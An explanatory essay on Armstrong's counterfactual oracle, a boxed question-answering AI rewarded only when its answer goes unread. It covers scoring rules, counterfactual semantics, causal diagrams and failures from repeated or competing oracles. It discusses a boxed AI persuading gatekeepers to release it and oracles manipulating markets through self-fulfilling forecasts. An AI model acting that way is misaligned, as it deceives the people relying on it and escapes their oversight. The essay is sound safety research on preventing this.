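# Whether the answers of a counterfactual oracle can be meaningful to the people who read them

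## What a counterfactual oracle is and why its answers concern a world without readers

A counterfactual oracle is a proposed question-answering AI that earns reward only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the design to get useful predictions from a very capable system without giving it a reason to manipulate the people who read them. Because of this reward rule, the oracle's best answer is a forecast of what happens if nobody reads the answer. Anyone who reads the forecast is already in a different situation from the one it describes.

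A counterfactual oracle is a kind of oracle, which in AI safety means an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, described an oracle as a confined AI with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. He argued that a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Research on the idea continues. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a system built around a predictor that never receives a training reward for the effects of its answers.

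### The manipulation problem

A confined oracle can affect the outside world only through its answers. Armstrong's first concern in 2013 was persuasion. He cited experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts, although the gatekeepers stood to win $10 by refusing. An AI much more intelligent than Yudkowsky would presumably be more persuasive.

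A more ordinary version of the problem arises even for an oracle rewarded only for accuracy. Suppose a trader asks it for the price of a company's shares one week from now. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the oracle could predict a price of zero. If enough people trust the oracle, the prediction may itself bankrupt the company within the week. The price would then be zero, and the oracle would receive full reward for an accurate forecast.

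The same question can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues noted in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) that traders who learn the answer will act on it, and their trades may falsify a forecast that would have been correct if no one had heard it. In both cases the question is performative, meaning that its outcome depends on what answer people read.

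If o is the oracle's answer, the reaction function f gives the outcome f(o) that one should expect once people have read o. A self-confirming prediction is an answer that comes true once someone announces it, so that f(o) = o. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate about such predictions among economists and sociologists back to Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1928 doubted that correct public predictions of social events were possible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied by using a fixed-point theorem to show that such predictions can exist.

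Questions often have several self-confirming answers, which is a bigger problem than whether one exists. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and a predicted fall likewise leads people to sell. Either forecast would be correct if the oracle issued it, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one it issues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, concedes that even a purely predictive AI would in effect be free to choose among such prophecies. Sometimes a self-confirming answer is also unwanted, because people who ask about future dangers hope to prevent them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a useful prediction of this kind is one that defeats itself.

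### How the design works

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead people to release it, and release brings the highest available reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would therefore choose such an output, whatever the question was.

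One could remove the temptation by switching the oracle off before anyone sees what it has written. Nothing its readers do could then raise its reward. Unfortunately the oracle would also have no incentive to write anything useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke keep the early shutdown and add a random exception to it:

1. People ask about some quantity F that a machine will later be able to measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
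2. The oracle produces an output o, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random process determines whether the erasure event, E, takes place. Its probability is small.
4. If E does not take place, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down immediately. Only after that do people read o.
5. If E does take place, nobody ever reads o. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of F to arrive from a source fixed in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close o came.

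An episode runs from a question to its reward. The designers intend the oracle to maximise its reward within the current episode and to place no value on anything later. If it also valued rewards from future episodes, it could use an answer that people read to arrange easier questions or friendlier questioners in those episodes.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe the same procedure as tossing a biased coin to choose between two modes. In "read mode", people see the answer and the reward is always zero. In "reward mode", the reward depends on accuracy, but nobody who could act on the answer sees it. The oracle therefore never has both the incentive and the means to influence the world. A machine still reads the answer in reward mode to score it, so Armstrong and O'Rourke make their argument conditional on the oracle being unable to manipulate that machine.

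### The reward and the best answer

In symbols the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a rule that scores the answer o against the true value of F.

The choice of S matters, because a careless rule can make it profitable to report something other than one's real estimate. A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting one's true expectation gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with first posing the problem, in 1950, of a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Brier's solution was the quadratic score. Much of the statistical literature treats it as a penalty to minimise; Armstrong and O'Rourke need a reward to maximise, so they put a minus sign in front:

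S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

To see why it works, suppose a share will be worth 40 with probability three quarters and 80 with probability one quarter. Its expected price is 50. A forecaster who reports 50 has an expected score of −300. Reporting 40, the most likely price, gives −400, as does reporting 60. In general, the expected squared error is the variance of F plus the squared distance between the report and the expectation of F. The forecaster can't change the variance, which is 300 here, so the expected score is highest when the report equals the expectation.

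Other scoring rules would also work. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) is a proper scoring rule for any strictly convex, differentiable function g. Setting g(o) = o² gives the quadratic score, apart from a term in F alone. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reviews a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage that this family is the class of scores that reward reporting the mean. The question doesn't have to be about a price. If F is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its expectation is the event's probability. One erasure event can also cover several questions, with their scores added together.

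All of this assumes that the forecaster can do nothing about the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) states the proviso explicitly: under a strictly proper scoring rule honesty is the only optimal response when the predictions are not performative. Take the erasure event away and let people read every answer, and the expected score of announcing o becomes

−[Var(F | o) + (f(o) − o)²]

where Var(F | o) is the variance of F once people have read o. Now both terms depend on the answer. The second vanishes at any self-confirming prediction. The first favours whichever announcement leaves the future least uncertain, so a proper score here pays the oracle for making the world predictable. The prophecy of bankruptcy does extremely well by this measure. Shares in a company that has certainly failed are worth zero with no variance, so the expected score is a perfect 0, against −300 for an honest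 forecast of 50 about a live and volatile business, even if announcing that forecast changes nothing.

Putting the erasure event back repairs this. The oracle earns nothing outside E, so its expected reward is the probability of erasure multiplied by the expected score given erasure:

E(R) = P(E) · E(S(F, o) | E) = −P(E) · [Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²]

(E followed by a bracket stands for an expectation, and E alone for the erasure event.) The random process fixes P(E), so the oracle cannot change it. The variance is out of reach as well, because when E happens nobody reads o and F turns out however it would have turned out anyway. For the same reason E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every possible o: once one knows that the answer went unread, learning what it was gives no further information about the expected outcome. That leaves the squared distance, which is zero when

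o = E(F | E)

The central result of the design is that the oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. This expected value does not depend on the answer o, so the oracle does not have to find a prediction that stays accurate once it is read, or choose among several self-fulfilling predictions.

The bankruptcy trick now loses. Say that erasure happens once in a hundred questions and that the share, left alone, has the prospects described above. Answering 50 yields an expected reward of −3. Answering zero yields −28, because in the only cases that count no investor hears the bad news and the company carries on trading. An output crafted to talk its way out of the box fares no better, since it earns zero when people read it and a poor score when they don't. The smallness of P(E) shrinks all the rewards by the same factor and leaves their ranking alone.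 (Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network on a toy version of the problem, with invented companies, and its error on the erased questions fell to zero.)

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasure events happen in the model that the system uses to compute its answer, instead of in the real world. In both versions, the system is meant to make its forecast as if no one will read it.

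### Erasure as the choice of training data

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that the design is a form of online supervised learning. The system learns by comparing its outputs with correct labels, and it keeps learning while it is in use. What Armstrong calls erasure is the random selection of the current episode for training. The real outcome becomes the label, and the output stays isolated until that label exists, so the output cannot affect the label. In all other episodes people read the output, and the system learns nothing from those episodes. Dai connects this to an idea that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had called counterfactual oversight, and quotes Christiano's argument that, because the random draw comes after the system has answered, a system that cannot predict the draw cannot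 distinguish training cases from ordinary ones, so good behaviour in training should carry over to ordinary use. The reward argument also depends on the draw being unpredictable, because an oracle that knew people were going to read its answer would expect a reward of zero whatever it wrote, and would have no reason to prefer the true forecast. Rubi and Johannes add that the procedure can teach something different from training on historical records, since its examples include questions whose answers people would normally have read and acted on. Dai did not consider the design safe in every respect, partly because training may not produce a system that pursues the intended score.

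### Armstrong's worry about meaning

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to either a counterfactual oracle or a low-bandwidth one, which has to pick its answer from a short list. He acknowledged that the safety measures limit how people can use the oracles. People can no longer ask whatever they like or hold a long conversation with the oracle to clarify terms. Armstrong also wrote in *Contest* (2019) that the counterfactual oracle's answer "might not even mean anything real to us", because it is about a world we don't inhabit.

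The oracle's answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that the erasure event has happened. The erasure world is the course of events in which it has happened, and the actual world is the one the reader is in. The trader who receives the answer 50 knows that the erasure world is not the actual one, because in the erasure world there would be no answer on the screen. Yet the trader is about to buy or sell shares in the actual world, where their price may depend on who else has seen the number and what they do about it. Can the trader still learn something worth acting on from a forecast that rests on a condition the trader knows to be false?

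## What the answer states, and three senses in which it could be meaningful

Armstrong's remark that an answer might mean nothing to its readers could be a complaint about any of three things. Perhaps readers can't understand the answer. Perhaps nothing makes it true or false, since it describes events that never happen. Or perhaps it is clear and true but irrelevant to any choice they face.

These problems can occur separately. The claim that Caesar would have used catapults if he had been in charge during the Korean War is easy to understand. But it is hard to say what would make it true, and in a different conversation one could just as well claim that he would have used the atom bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses this example, from W. V. Quine, to show how much such sentences depend on context. A forecast of rain in Lima is clear and will turn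 out true or false, but it doesn't help someone in Oslo decide whether to take an umbrella.

Even a statement about one's own options can seem true without being a guide to action. In *Action-guiding counterfactuals*, Pruss (2026) imagines Alice, who cannot lie, knows everything about human affairs, and has no real power over them except by answering questions. Someone asks her whether there is poverty. Alice reasons that if she were to say there is none, there would be none, because she only says what is true. Since a world without poverty is much better, she says there is none. Pruss calls this absurd, although the conditional Alice relies on seems to follow from plausible premises. Her saying it would be perfect evidence that there was no poverty, but it would do nothing to end poverty.

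There is fairly good reason to think that readers can understand a counterfactual oracle's answer and that the answer is true. Whether it bears on their choices is a harder question, which Heitzig raises by objecting that the answer describes the wrong world.

### Can readers understand it?

Armstrong (2019) argued in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a counterfactual prediction is the easier kind to interpret. Paul Christiano had asked whether the design needed a reward function or could use a plain sequence predictor, which receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Armstrong replied that it could. Whenever erasure happens, the system receives a special message saying so, which becomes part of its history. It always predicts the next observation on the assumption that this message has just arrived. Without that assumption, it would be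 looking for a self-confirming prediction.

People know in the abstract what a self-confirming prediction is, but unless they understand the structure of the world very well, they have no idea what that prediction might be. They can explain the counterfactual prediction in one sentence, as what would have happened if they had not seen it. In Armstrong's words, "there are no loops in the definition".

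Suppose that 300 people would come to a festival if nobody heard a forecast, and that announcing a forecast of o visitors brings in another o/2. Attendance is then f(o) = 300 + o/2, and the only self-confirming prediction is 600. An organiser who hears "600" cannot tell from this how many people would come without a forecast. If another festival would draw 540 people without a forecast, and announcing one brought in another o/10, its self-confirming prediction would also be 600, since 540 + 600/10 = 600. A counterfactual oracle would answer 300 for the first festival and 540 for the second.

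Armstrong is right about where the number comes from, but the self-confirming prediction is easier to understand in another way. An organiser who knows that the prediction of 600 will hold even after it is announced knows it means that 600 people will come. It is still unclear why the predictor arrived at 600, and whether some other number would also have come true. The origin of the counterfactual answer is clear, but the reader has to keep adding "if nobody had read this", which is easy to forget.

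The loop stays out only if the outcome after an erasure really is independent of the answer. With h for the history so far, and o and o′ for any two answers the oracle might give, Armstrong's condition is

P(F | h, E, o) = P(F | h, E, o′)

for every possible value of F. Once erasure has happened, the outcome has the same probabilities whatever the oracle wrote. The derivation of the best answer, E(F | E), needs this only for the expected value of F. Armstrong's version covers the whole distribution, so it also protects questions about, say, the chance of a crash. Armstrong expects the condition to hold if the designers have done their work well and no information leaks out, so it is really a demand on the people and machines around the oracle. A technician who looks at a stored answer before the outcome is known could break it. The outcome might then depend on the answer in the erasure world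 too, and the loop would be back.

### What makes it true or false?

A counterfactual is a sentence about what would have happened. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis each developed a version of the most popular philosophical account of when such sentences are true. The account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in all of the worlds nearest to ours where A happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker allows at most one nearest world, while Lewis allows ties.

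What the answer states then depends on what "nearest" means. Lewis first proposed overall similarity, and in 1975 Kit Fine showed why that fails. If Nixon had pressed the button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is much more like ours than a world where the war happens, so overall similarity wrongly implies that there would have been no war.

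The same mistake would make an oracle's answer nonsensical. Suppose a share price jumps because thousands of people have read the oracle's forecast. If nearness is judged by overall similarity, the nearest erasure world might be one in which nobody sees the forecast but thousands of people happen to buy the shares that day anyway. The counterfactual price would then be much the same as the price when people read the forecast.

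In 1979 Lewis replaced overall similarity with a ranked list of criteria. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, the second is to maximize the region where the two worlds match exactly, and the third is to avoid small, local violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

On this ranking, the erasure world is easy to identify. It shares the reader's entire past up to the random draw, which comes out the other way. This requires at most one small violation of the laws of nature, and none if the device is truly random. Events then follow their ordinary course without anyone reading the answer, and nothing brings them back towards what actually happened.

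Most counterfactuals are much messier than this. In 1947 Nelson Goodman pointed out that "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" takes for granted that there is oxygen, that the match is dry and so on, and he could find no way to say which background facts to keep without going round in a circle. The oracle's designers have largely avoided this problem by building a physical device whose output marks the point where the two worlds part. (Other ways of imagining the readers away, such as supposing that nobody had built an oracle, lack such a clear starting point.)

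The oracle's answer is an expected value, which need not be a possible outcome. In the earlier example, the oracle answers 50 for the share price, but the price is 40 or 80 in every erasure world, so "the price would have been 50" is false. The answer makes sense only as a claim about chances. According to one analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "if A had happened, C would have had chance x" is true if the chance of C given A was x shortly before it became settled that A would not happen. A standard objection is that "shortly before" is vague, but for the oracle it means just before the draw. The answer 50 is true if the possible prices, weighted by their chances at that moment given erasure, average 50.

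Reading the answer as an expected value also protects it from an argument by the philosopher Alan Hájek, who holds that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. Quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that all the air in an office would end up outside it, so it is not strictly true that anyone in the office would breathe normally. An expected value already accounts for such remote chances.

Ernest Adams thought that conditionals have no truth conditions, only degrees of assertability. For a counterfactual of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened", he thought the degree depends on how probable the speaker thought C was given A before learning that A was false. This view hardly changes the verdict on the oracle, because the oracle works out its answer before the draw, when it does not yet know whether erasure will happen. Its answer would therefore still be more or less assertable,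 even if it could not be true or false.

The timing matters when readers look back. Suppose the trader reads "50", and a week later an unrelated earthquake destroys the company's main factory. The trader may well conclude that the price would have collapsed even if nobody had read the answer. People often keep later facts fixed in this way. In an example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, someone declines to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems right to tell them that they would have won, although Lewis's ranking gives no reason to hold the result of the toss fixed, and Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such cases. The oracle answers without hindsight, averaging over futures with and without an earthquake, so the earthquake doesn't show that its answer was wrong.

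Judgements made with hindsight also require more knowledge. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, give the example of Ann and Bob. Bob goes to 90% of the parties Ann goes to and stays away from 90% of the parties she misses. Tonight neither is there. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If illness or a deadline sometimes keeps him at home when she goes, the answer is 90%. If instead the only exceptions occur when he is angry with Ann and does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%, because he would be there tonight if he were angry. The statistics are the same in both cases, so choosing between the answers requires knowing the mechanism behind them. Before the party, the chance that Bob will come if Ann does is 90% under either mechanism. An oracle's answer is like a forecast made at that point, so it can be right without settling which mechanism is at work.

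Nobody can observe the erasure world that corresponds to an answer they have read. The design instead provides a random sample of other questions for which erasure happened and a machine checked the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the scoring works for the answers they don't read. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, the answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. Without a test, the erasure world contains no result for the answer to be right or wrong about.

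### Learning of an erasure and causing one

The oracle's answer, E(F | E), is an expectation conditional on erasure. Readers will probably take it as a causal claim about what would happen if something kept the answer from them and changed nothing else. The two can be very different, and Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, gives them separate notation. P(y | X = x) is the probability of y after one observes that X has the value x, and P(y | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets X to x. Seeing a dark screen is evidence about whatever made it dark, but switching the screen off gives no such evidence because, as *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) notes, an intervention affects only what lies downstream of it.

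Let b stand for the state of everything else that could affect the outcome at the time of the draw. Then

E(F | E) = Σ P(b | E) · E(F | E, b)

E(F | do(E)) = Σ P(b) · E(F | E, b)

where both sums run over all possible states b. The only difference is in the weights. Observing an erasure makes some background states more likely than others, while causing one doesn't. If the draw is independent of the background, P(b | E) equals P(b) and the two expectations are the same. Clinical trials use the same trick. Balke and Pearl note that assigning treatments at random rules out a common cause of the assignment and of the patients' other characteristics. The erasure draw is in effect a randomised trial in which the treatment is not getting an answer.

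A hypothetical factory shows what happens without an independent draw. It makes 1,000 engines in a normal week, but only 400 in the two weeks out of a hundred when a power cut on Monday morning damages the machinery. Every Sunday night the managers ask an oracle how many engines the factory will make that week, and the answer appears on a screen on Monday morning. Nothing they do after reading it changes production. To save the cost of a random device, the engineers count an answer as erased when a power cut blanks the screen. A battery keeps the scoring machine running.

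This oracle's best answer is 400, since the factory makes 400 engines in every week in which it can earn a reward. But the managers see the answer only when the power is on, and then the factory makes 1,000. The answer misses by 600 engines, although the question isn't performative at all. If someone simply unplugged the screen on a random Monday, expected production would be

0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 400 = 988

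and 988 is also what the oracle would answer if an independent random device controlled the erasures. Strictly speaking, 400 is not a mistake. It is the correct expectation for weeks with an erasure. It is false only as a statement of what would have happened if the managers had not seen the screen, which is how they would naturally take it.

Adding a random device doesn't fully solve the problem if accidents still count as erasures. Suppose the device calls for erasure in 1% of weeks, independently of the power cuts. An erasure then happens in 2.98% of weeks, and about two thirds of those weeks have a power cut. The best answer is (0.02 × 400 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 1,000) / 0.0298, or about 597. Raising the rate of random erasures to 10% brings it up to about 898. Keeping deliberate erasures rare makes the oracle more useful, but it also gives accidents more influence on its answers. A better solution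 is to pay the reward only when the random device has called for erasure, whatever else has happened to the screen. The best answer is then 988 at any rate of random erasure.

The reaction function f should likewise include only the effects of announcing the forecast. When a well-informed oracle forecasts that a company will go bankrupt, the forecast is evidence that the company's accounts are in a terrible state, and it may also cause a panic. Only the panic is a reaction to the announcement. Heitzig therefore recommends treating the report as an intervention if the oracle regards its own answers as the result of earlier causes, such as its own parameters. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe can model the release of a prediction in the same way.

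### Both worlds in one diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a network. Squares are decisions, diamonds are rewards, the remaining nodes are other variables, and arrows show what influences what. Everitt and colleagues use one to show an ordinary question-answering system that is rewarded for accuracy. An arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer, and another runs from the state of the world to the reward. The system can therefore get more reward by giving answers that change the world.

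The counterfactual oracle uses a twin network, which *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) credits to a 1994 paper by Balke and Pearl. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes it as "two interlinked networks", one for the real world and one for the counterfactual world. Background variables link the two networks and have the same values in both. In the Ann and Bob example, Bob's mood and health would be background variables, so if he isn't angry in the actual world, he isn't angry in the world where Ann goes to the party either.

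For the oracle, the actual half contains the state of the world after people have read the answer, and the counterfactual half contains the state of the world if nobody reads it. The reward depends on the answer and on the counterfactual state. An arrow runs from the answer to the actual state, but the actual state has no influence on the reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the oracle therefore has no incentive to influence the actual world, and so no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

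This applies a general test. By the definition in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), there is an intervention incentive on a variable if controlling that variable would raise the best reward the agent can expect. Such an incentive can exist only if a directed path leads from the variable to the reward. A path leads there from the counterfactual state of the world but not from the actual state, so the oracle would benefit if the unread world were easier to predict. But it cannot make that world easier to predict, because no arrow runs from its answer to the counterfactual state. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) later introduced the instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether an agent can influence its reward through a given variable. The oracle cannot do so through either state of the world.

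Conclusions drawn from a diagram of this kind depend on its arrows being correct. If a technician leaks a stored answer, there is an arrow from the answer to the counterfactual state, and the incentive to manipulate returns. The factory with the power cuts departs from the diagram in a different way. The power supply is a background variable, so in a twin network it must be the same in both halves. If the power is on while the managers read the answer, it is also on in the counterfactual half, where the screen is blank for some other reason. But the factory's oracle learned from weeks in which the power was off. That arrangement gives it no reason to manipulate anyone, yet its answer is 600 engines too low. So removing the incentive to manipulate does not by itself ensure that the answer describes the world in the other half of the diagram.

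When the draw is independent, the answer describes the counterfactual world, and the shared background variables connect that world to the reader's own. A company's debts, its order book and the skill of its managers are the same in both halves of the diagram at the moment of the draw, and the answer carries information about all of them. The actual state of the world also depends on the answer itself, and the diagram doesn't show how large that effect is.

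## Which world without readers the oracle describes

Several different worlds fit the assumption that nobody reads the answer. In one, people ask their question and see a blank screen. In another, they never had an oracle, and in a third, nobody could build one. People would behave differently in each world, so the oracle's best answer would differ too, and so would what an actual reader can learn from it.

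A rule from Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy experiment makes the differences easy to see. An invented company earns a profit of F if nobody sees a forecast. If people read a forecast of o, investors and customers respond to it, and the company earns 0.7F + 0.6o. For a company with F = 6, the reaction function is

f(o) = 4.2 + 0.6o

Announcing 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, and the only self-confirming prediction is 10.5. An oracle that describes the company as it would be without any forecast should answer 6.

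### Four ways to remove the readers

Rubi and Johannes compare several versions of the world without readers. Armstrong's version only hides the answer, so it stays closest to the actual world. It keeps the same companies, laws and AI systems, which makes it suitable for questions on almost any subject, provided that reading the answer doesn't change the outcome too much. Engineers also know how to train an oracle for this version, by erasing answers at random, but the training is slow. If 1% of answers are erased, 10,000 questions give only about 100 training examples, and none can be used until its outcome is known.

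One could instead ask what would happen if this particular oracle did not exist. Nobody would then be sitting in front of a blank screen, but that world would differ from the actual one since before the oracle was built, and everything people did because of its earlier answers would be missing. A bigger problem is that people who wanted an oracle enough to build one would probably build another. The oracle would then have to predict its replacement's answers, and the replacement would face the same problem. Rubi and Johannes expect this to continue until it reaches a self-confirming prediction. The counterfactual works better on minor topics, where nobody would bother with a replacement, and there it could show how much difference the oracle has made. Training for it is awkward because, although records from before the oracle existed come from a world without it, nobody can remove an oracle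 from the present for a single question and see what happens.

Supposing that no oracle can exist rules out the replacements, but it describes a world much further from the actual one. It is also unclear what to exclude, because trading programs already make forecasts that move markets, and people can inflate an asset bubble without any machine.

How much this distance matters depends on the question. Rubi and Johannes contrast two uses. Research on AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, could be valuable even if it came from a world without AI systems. A proof is valid wherever someone writes it down, although researchers in that world would have no AI systems to experiment on. Advice on how to delay artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would be much less useful. Good advice depends on who is building such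 systems and how their rivals would respond, and nobody is building them in a world without AI.

Nobody knows how to train an oracle to describe this world either, because nobody can check the answers to a random sample of questions in a world where oracles are impossible. A language model might be able to describe such a world by continuing a text that is set in it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers texts in which a disaster destroys the chip factories or AI research goes into a long slump. However, the text only gives the model observations, which can't completely rule out that somebody has a powerful AI anyway. The model might also disbelieve a text that changes the past. A model trained on data up to 2022 has evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so it might treat a report of one as fiction or deception rather than as a premise.

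A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post proposed keeping the oracles and supposing that nobody can ever read their predictions, as if by a law of nature. People would then have no reason to build a replacement, and the world would stay closer to ours. But engineers can hide only the answers of the oracles they control.

The remaining option is to show people the fixed answers of a simpler predictor in place of the oracle's. Suppose people read a forecast of 5 that comes from a formula, such as the company's average profit over the past few years. The oracle's best answer is then f(5) = 7.2. If the formula gives 8, the best answer is 9. This world is close to the actual one, and people in it have a forecast to react to, which helps when a blank screen would itself change their behaviour. Because the oracle's answer depends on the formula, Rubi and Johannes warn against letting the oracle influence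 which formula is chosen.

Engineers could train for this by occasionally showing people the formula's number and scoring the oracle's hidden answer against the outcome. But people probably react less to an average of past profits than to a trusted oracle. To get the same reaction, the engineers would have to tell people that the formula's number came from the oracle. If they label it honestly, the oracle learns to predict what happens when people have a forecast they don't much trust.

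### Asking again after an erasure

Even with Armstrong's version, people's behaviour after an erasure affects the answer. They know that they asked a question and got nothing back, so the erasure world differs from one in which nobody asked. A bank regulator who asks whether a bank will fail and sees a blank screen may send in auditors because the question is still open, and the oracle has to take that audit into account.

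Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again after an erasure, though that is the obvious thing to do. Suppose there are two oracles with erasure events E₁ and E₂, and people turn to Oracle 2 whenever an erasure hides Oracle 1's answer. These people want to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome without either oracle's influence. But Oracle 1's best answer is E(F | E₁), and after E₁ people will usually be reading Oracle 2's answer.

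For the company, with an erasure rate of 1%, Oracle 2 answers 6, because it earns a reward only if its answer stays hidden as well. After E₁ there is thus a 99% chance that people read "6" and the company earns 7.8, and a 1% chance that they read nothing and it earns 6. Oracle 1's best answer is

0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.782

Most of the time there is no erasure and people read 7.78. If they take it for the profit the company would have made without any forecast, their estimate is almost 30% too high.

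Asking again is less obviously dangerous. Consider a project that will succeed unless people hear that it will fail. Oracle 2 predicts success because it describes a world in which nobody has heard a forecast. Oracle 1 also predicts success, because after E₁ people either hear "success" from Oracle 2 or hear nothing. The two conditional expectations agree because hearing "success" doesn't change the outcome, whereas they disagree about the company because hearing "6" does. In both cases, the reasoning ends with Oracle 2, whose answer doesn't depend on anyone reading a forecast.

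If people keep asking until they get an answer, there is no last oracle and the chain never ends. Let o be the answer that every oracle gives, and V the expected profit after an erasure. People will then either read the next answer, with probability 0.99, or face another erasure and be back where they started:

V = 0.99 · f(o) + 0.01 · V

This gives V = f(o). The best answer is the expected profit after an erasure, so o = V, and therefore o = f(o). The oracle's answer is 10.5, the self-confirming prediction that erasure was supposed to avoid. In the other example, "failure" is now a correct answer, because anyone whose answer was erased would ask again, hear "failure" and give up. "Success" is also correct, so the accuracy score no longer determines which answer the oracle gives.

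Limits on asking again help only partly. The first answer is 7.78 if people can ask again once, 8.86 if they can ask again twice, and 7.28 if they can ask again without limit but give up half the time after each erasure.

Rubi and Johannes think people would break the rule in practice, because they want answers to all their questions. People might rephrase a question or split it into parts. For example, someone whose profit forecast disappeared could ask about revenue and costs separately and subtract. The oracle's training examples would then come from a world that its predictions on the topic had influenced.

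Designers could instead have the oracle assume that its answers to any later questions on the topic will also be erased. But if 1% of answers are erased, three erasures in a row happen only about one time in a million, so the oracle would have almost no examples to learn from. It would also have to predict the behaviour of people who had asked the same thing over and over and got nothing, and they may behave quite strangely. It seems easier to stop people from asking again.

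### How several oracles bring back self-confirming predictions

A ban on repeated questions does nothing about someone else's oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if its own answer stays hidden but people read the other's.

Suppose the two labs ask about the company's profit instead, and people who see only one forecast react to it according to f. If DeepMind's oracle starts with an answer of 6, the rounds go as follows:

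1. OpenAI's oracle predicts what happens when people read "6", and answers 7.8.
2. DeepMind's oracle now has to allow for people reading "7.8", and answers 8.88.
3. OpenAI's oracle has to allow for "8.88", and answers 9.53.

The answers keep rising towards 10.5, the only value at which neither oracle would revise its answer. If people then see both forecasts and treat the two identical numbers as one forecast, the company earns 10.5, so the two labs' counterfactual oracles have together produced a self-confirming prediction.

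A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that training can have the same effect even if the oracles don't work through these rounds deliberately. An erasure hides one oracle's answer but leaves the others' answers public, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the others have influenced.

The forecast for this company comes true, so the result might seem harmless. Having several self-confirming predictions is more worrying. Heitzig shows that if f is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, starting from the outcome without a forecast and applying f repeatedly leads to one of these predictions, and the starting point determines which one. Imagine a bank where 12% of depositors would withdraw their money this month if nobody made a forecast. If people read a forecast of o%, then (1.5o − 5)% withdraw,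 with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 100. A single counterfactual oracle answers 12. Applying f repeatedly then gives 13, 14.5, 16.75 and so on, reaching 100 after ten rounds. If only 8% would have withdrawn without a forecast, the same process would reach zero. A small difference in the starting point can therefore lead to either a calm month or a run on the bank, and the oracles' forecasts would help to cause whichever one happens.

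Each oracle could instead predict a world in which it doesn't exist. With two such oracles, each predicts a world containing only the other. In that world, the other oracle predicts a world with no oracles and answers 6, so both original oracles answer 7.8. Three oracles would all answer 8.88, and four would all answer 9.53. The chain of predictions ends after a fixed number of steps, but only if people in these imagined worlds don't build replacement oracles.

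Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding such interactions requires a world in which oracles cannot exist, which nobody knows how to train for. The commenter's remark suggests an easier remedy, since the problem arises when the oracles' owners don't share a single random number generator. If one random draw controls every oracle, all the answers disappear together and each oracle's best answer is 6 again. The owners would have to accept losing their forecasts at the same moment, and a single lab that refused to join could make the arrangement fail for everyone. The difficulty extends beyond Armstrong's design. Bengio and colleagues make their safety argument for a single predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact.

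### Erasures that happen only in a model

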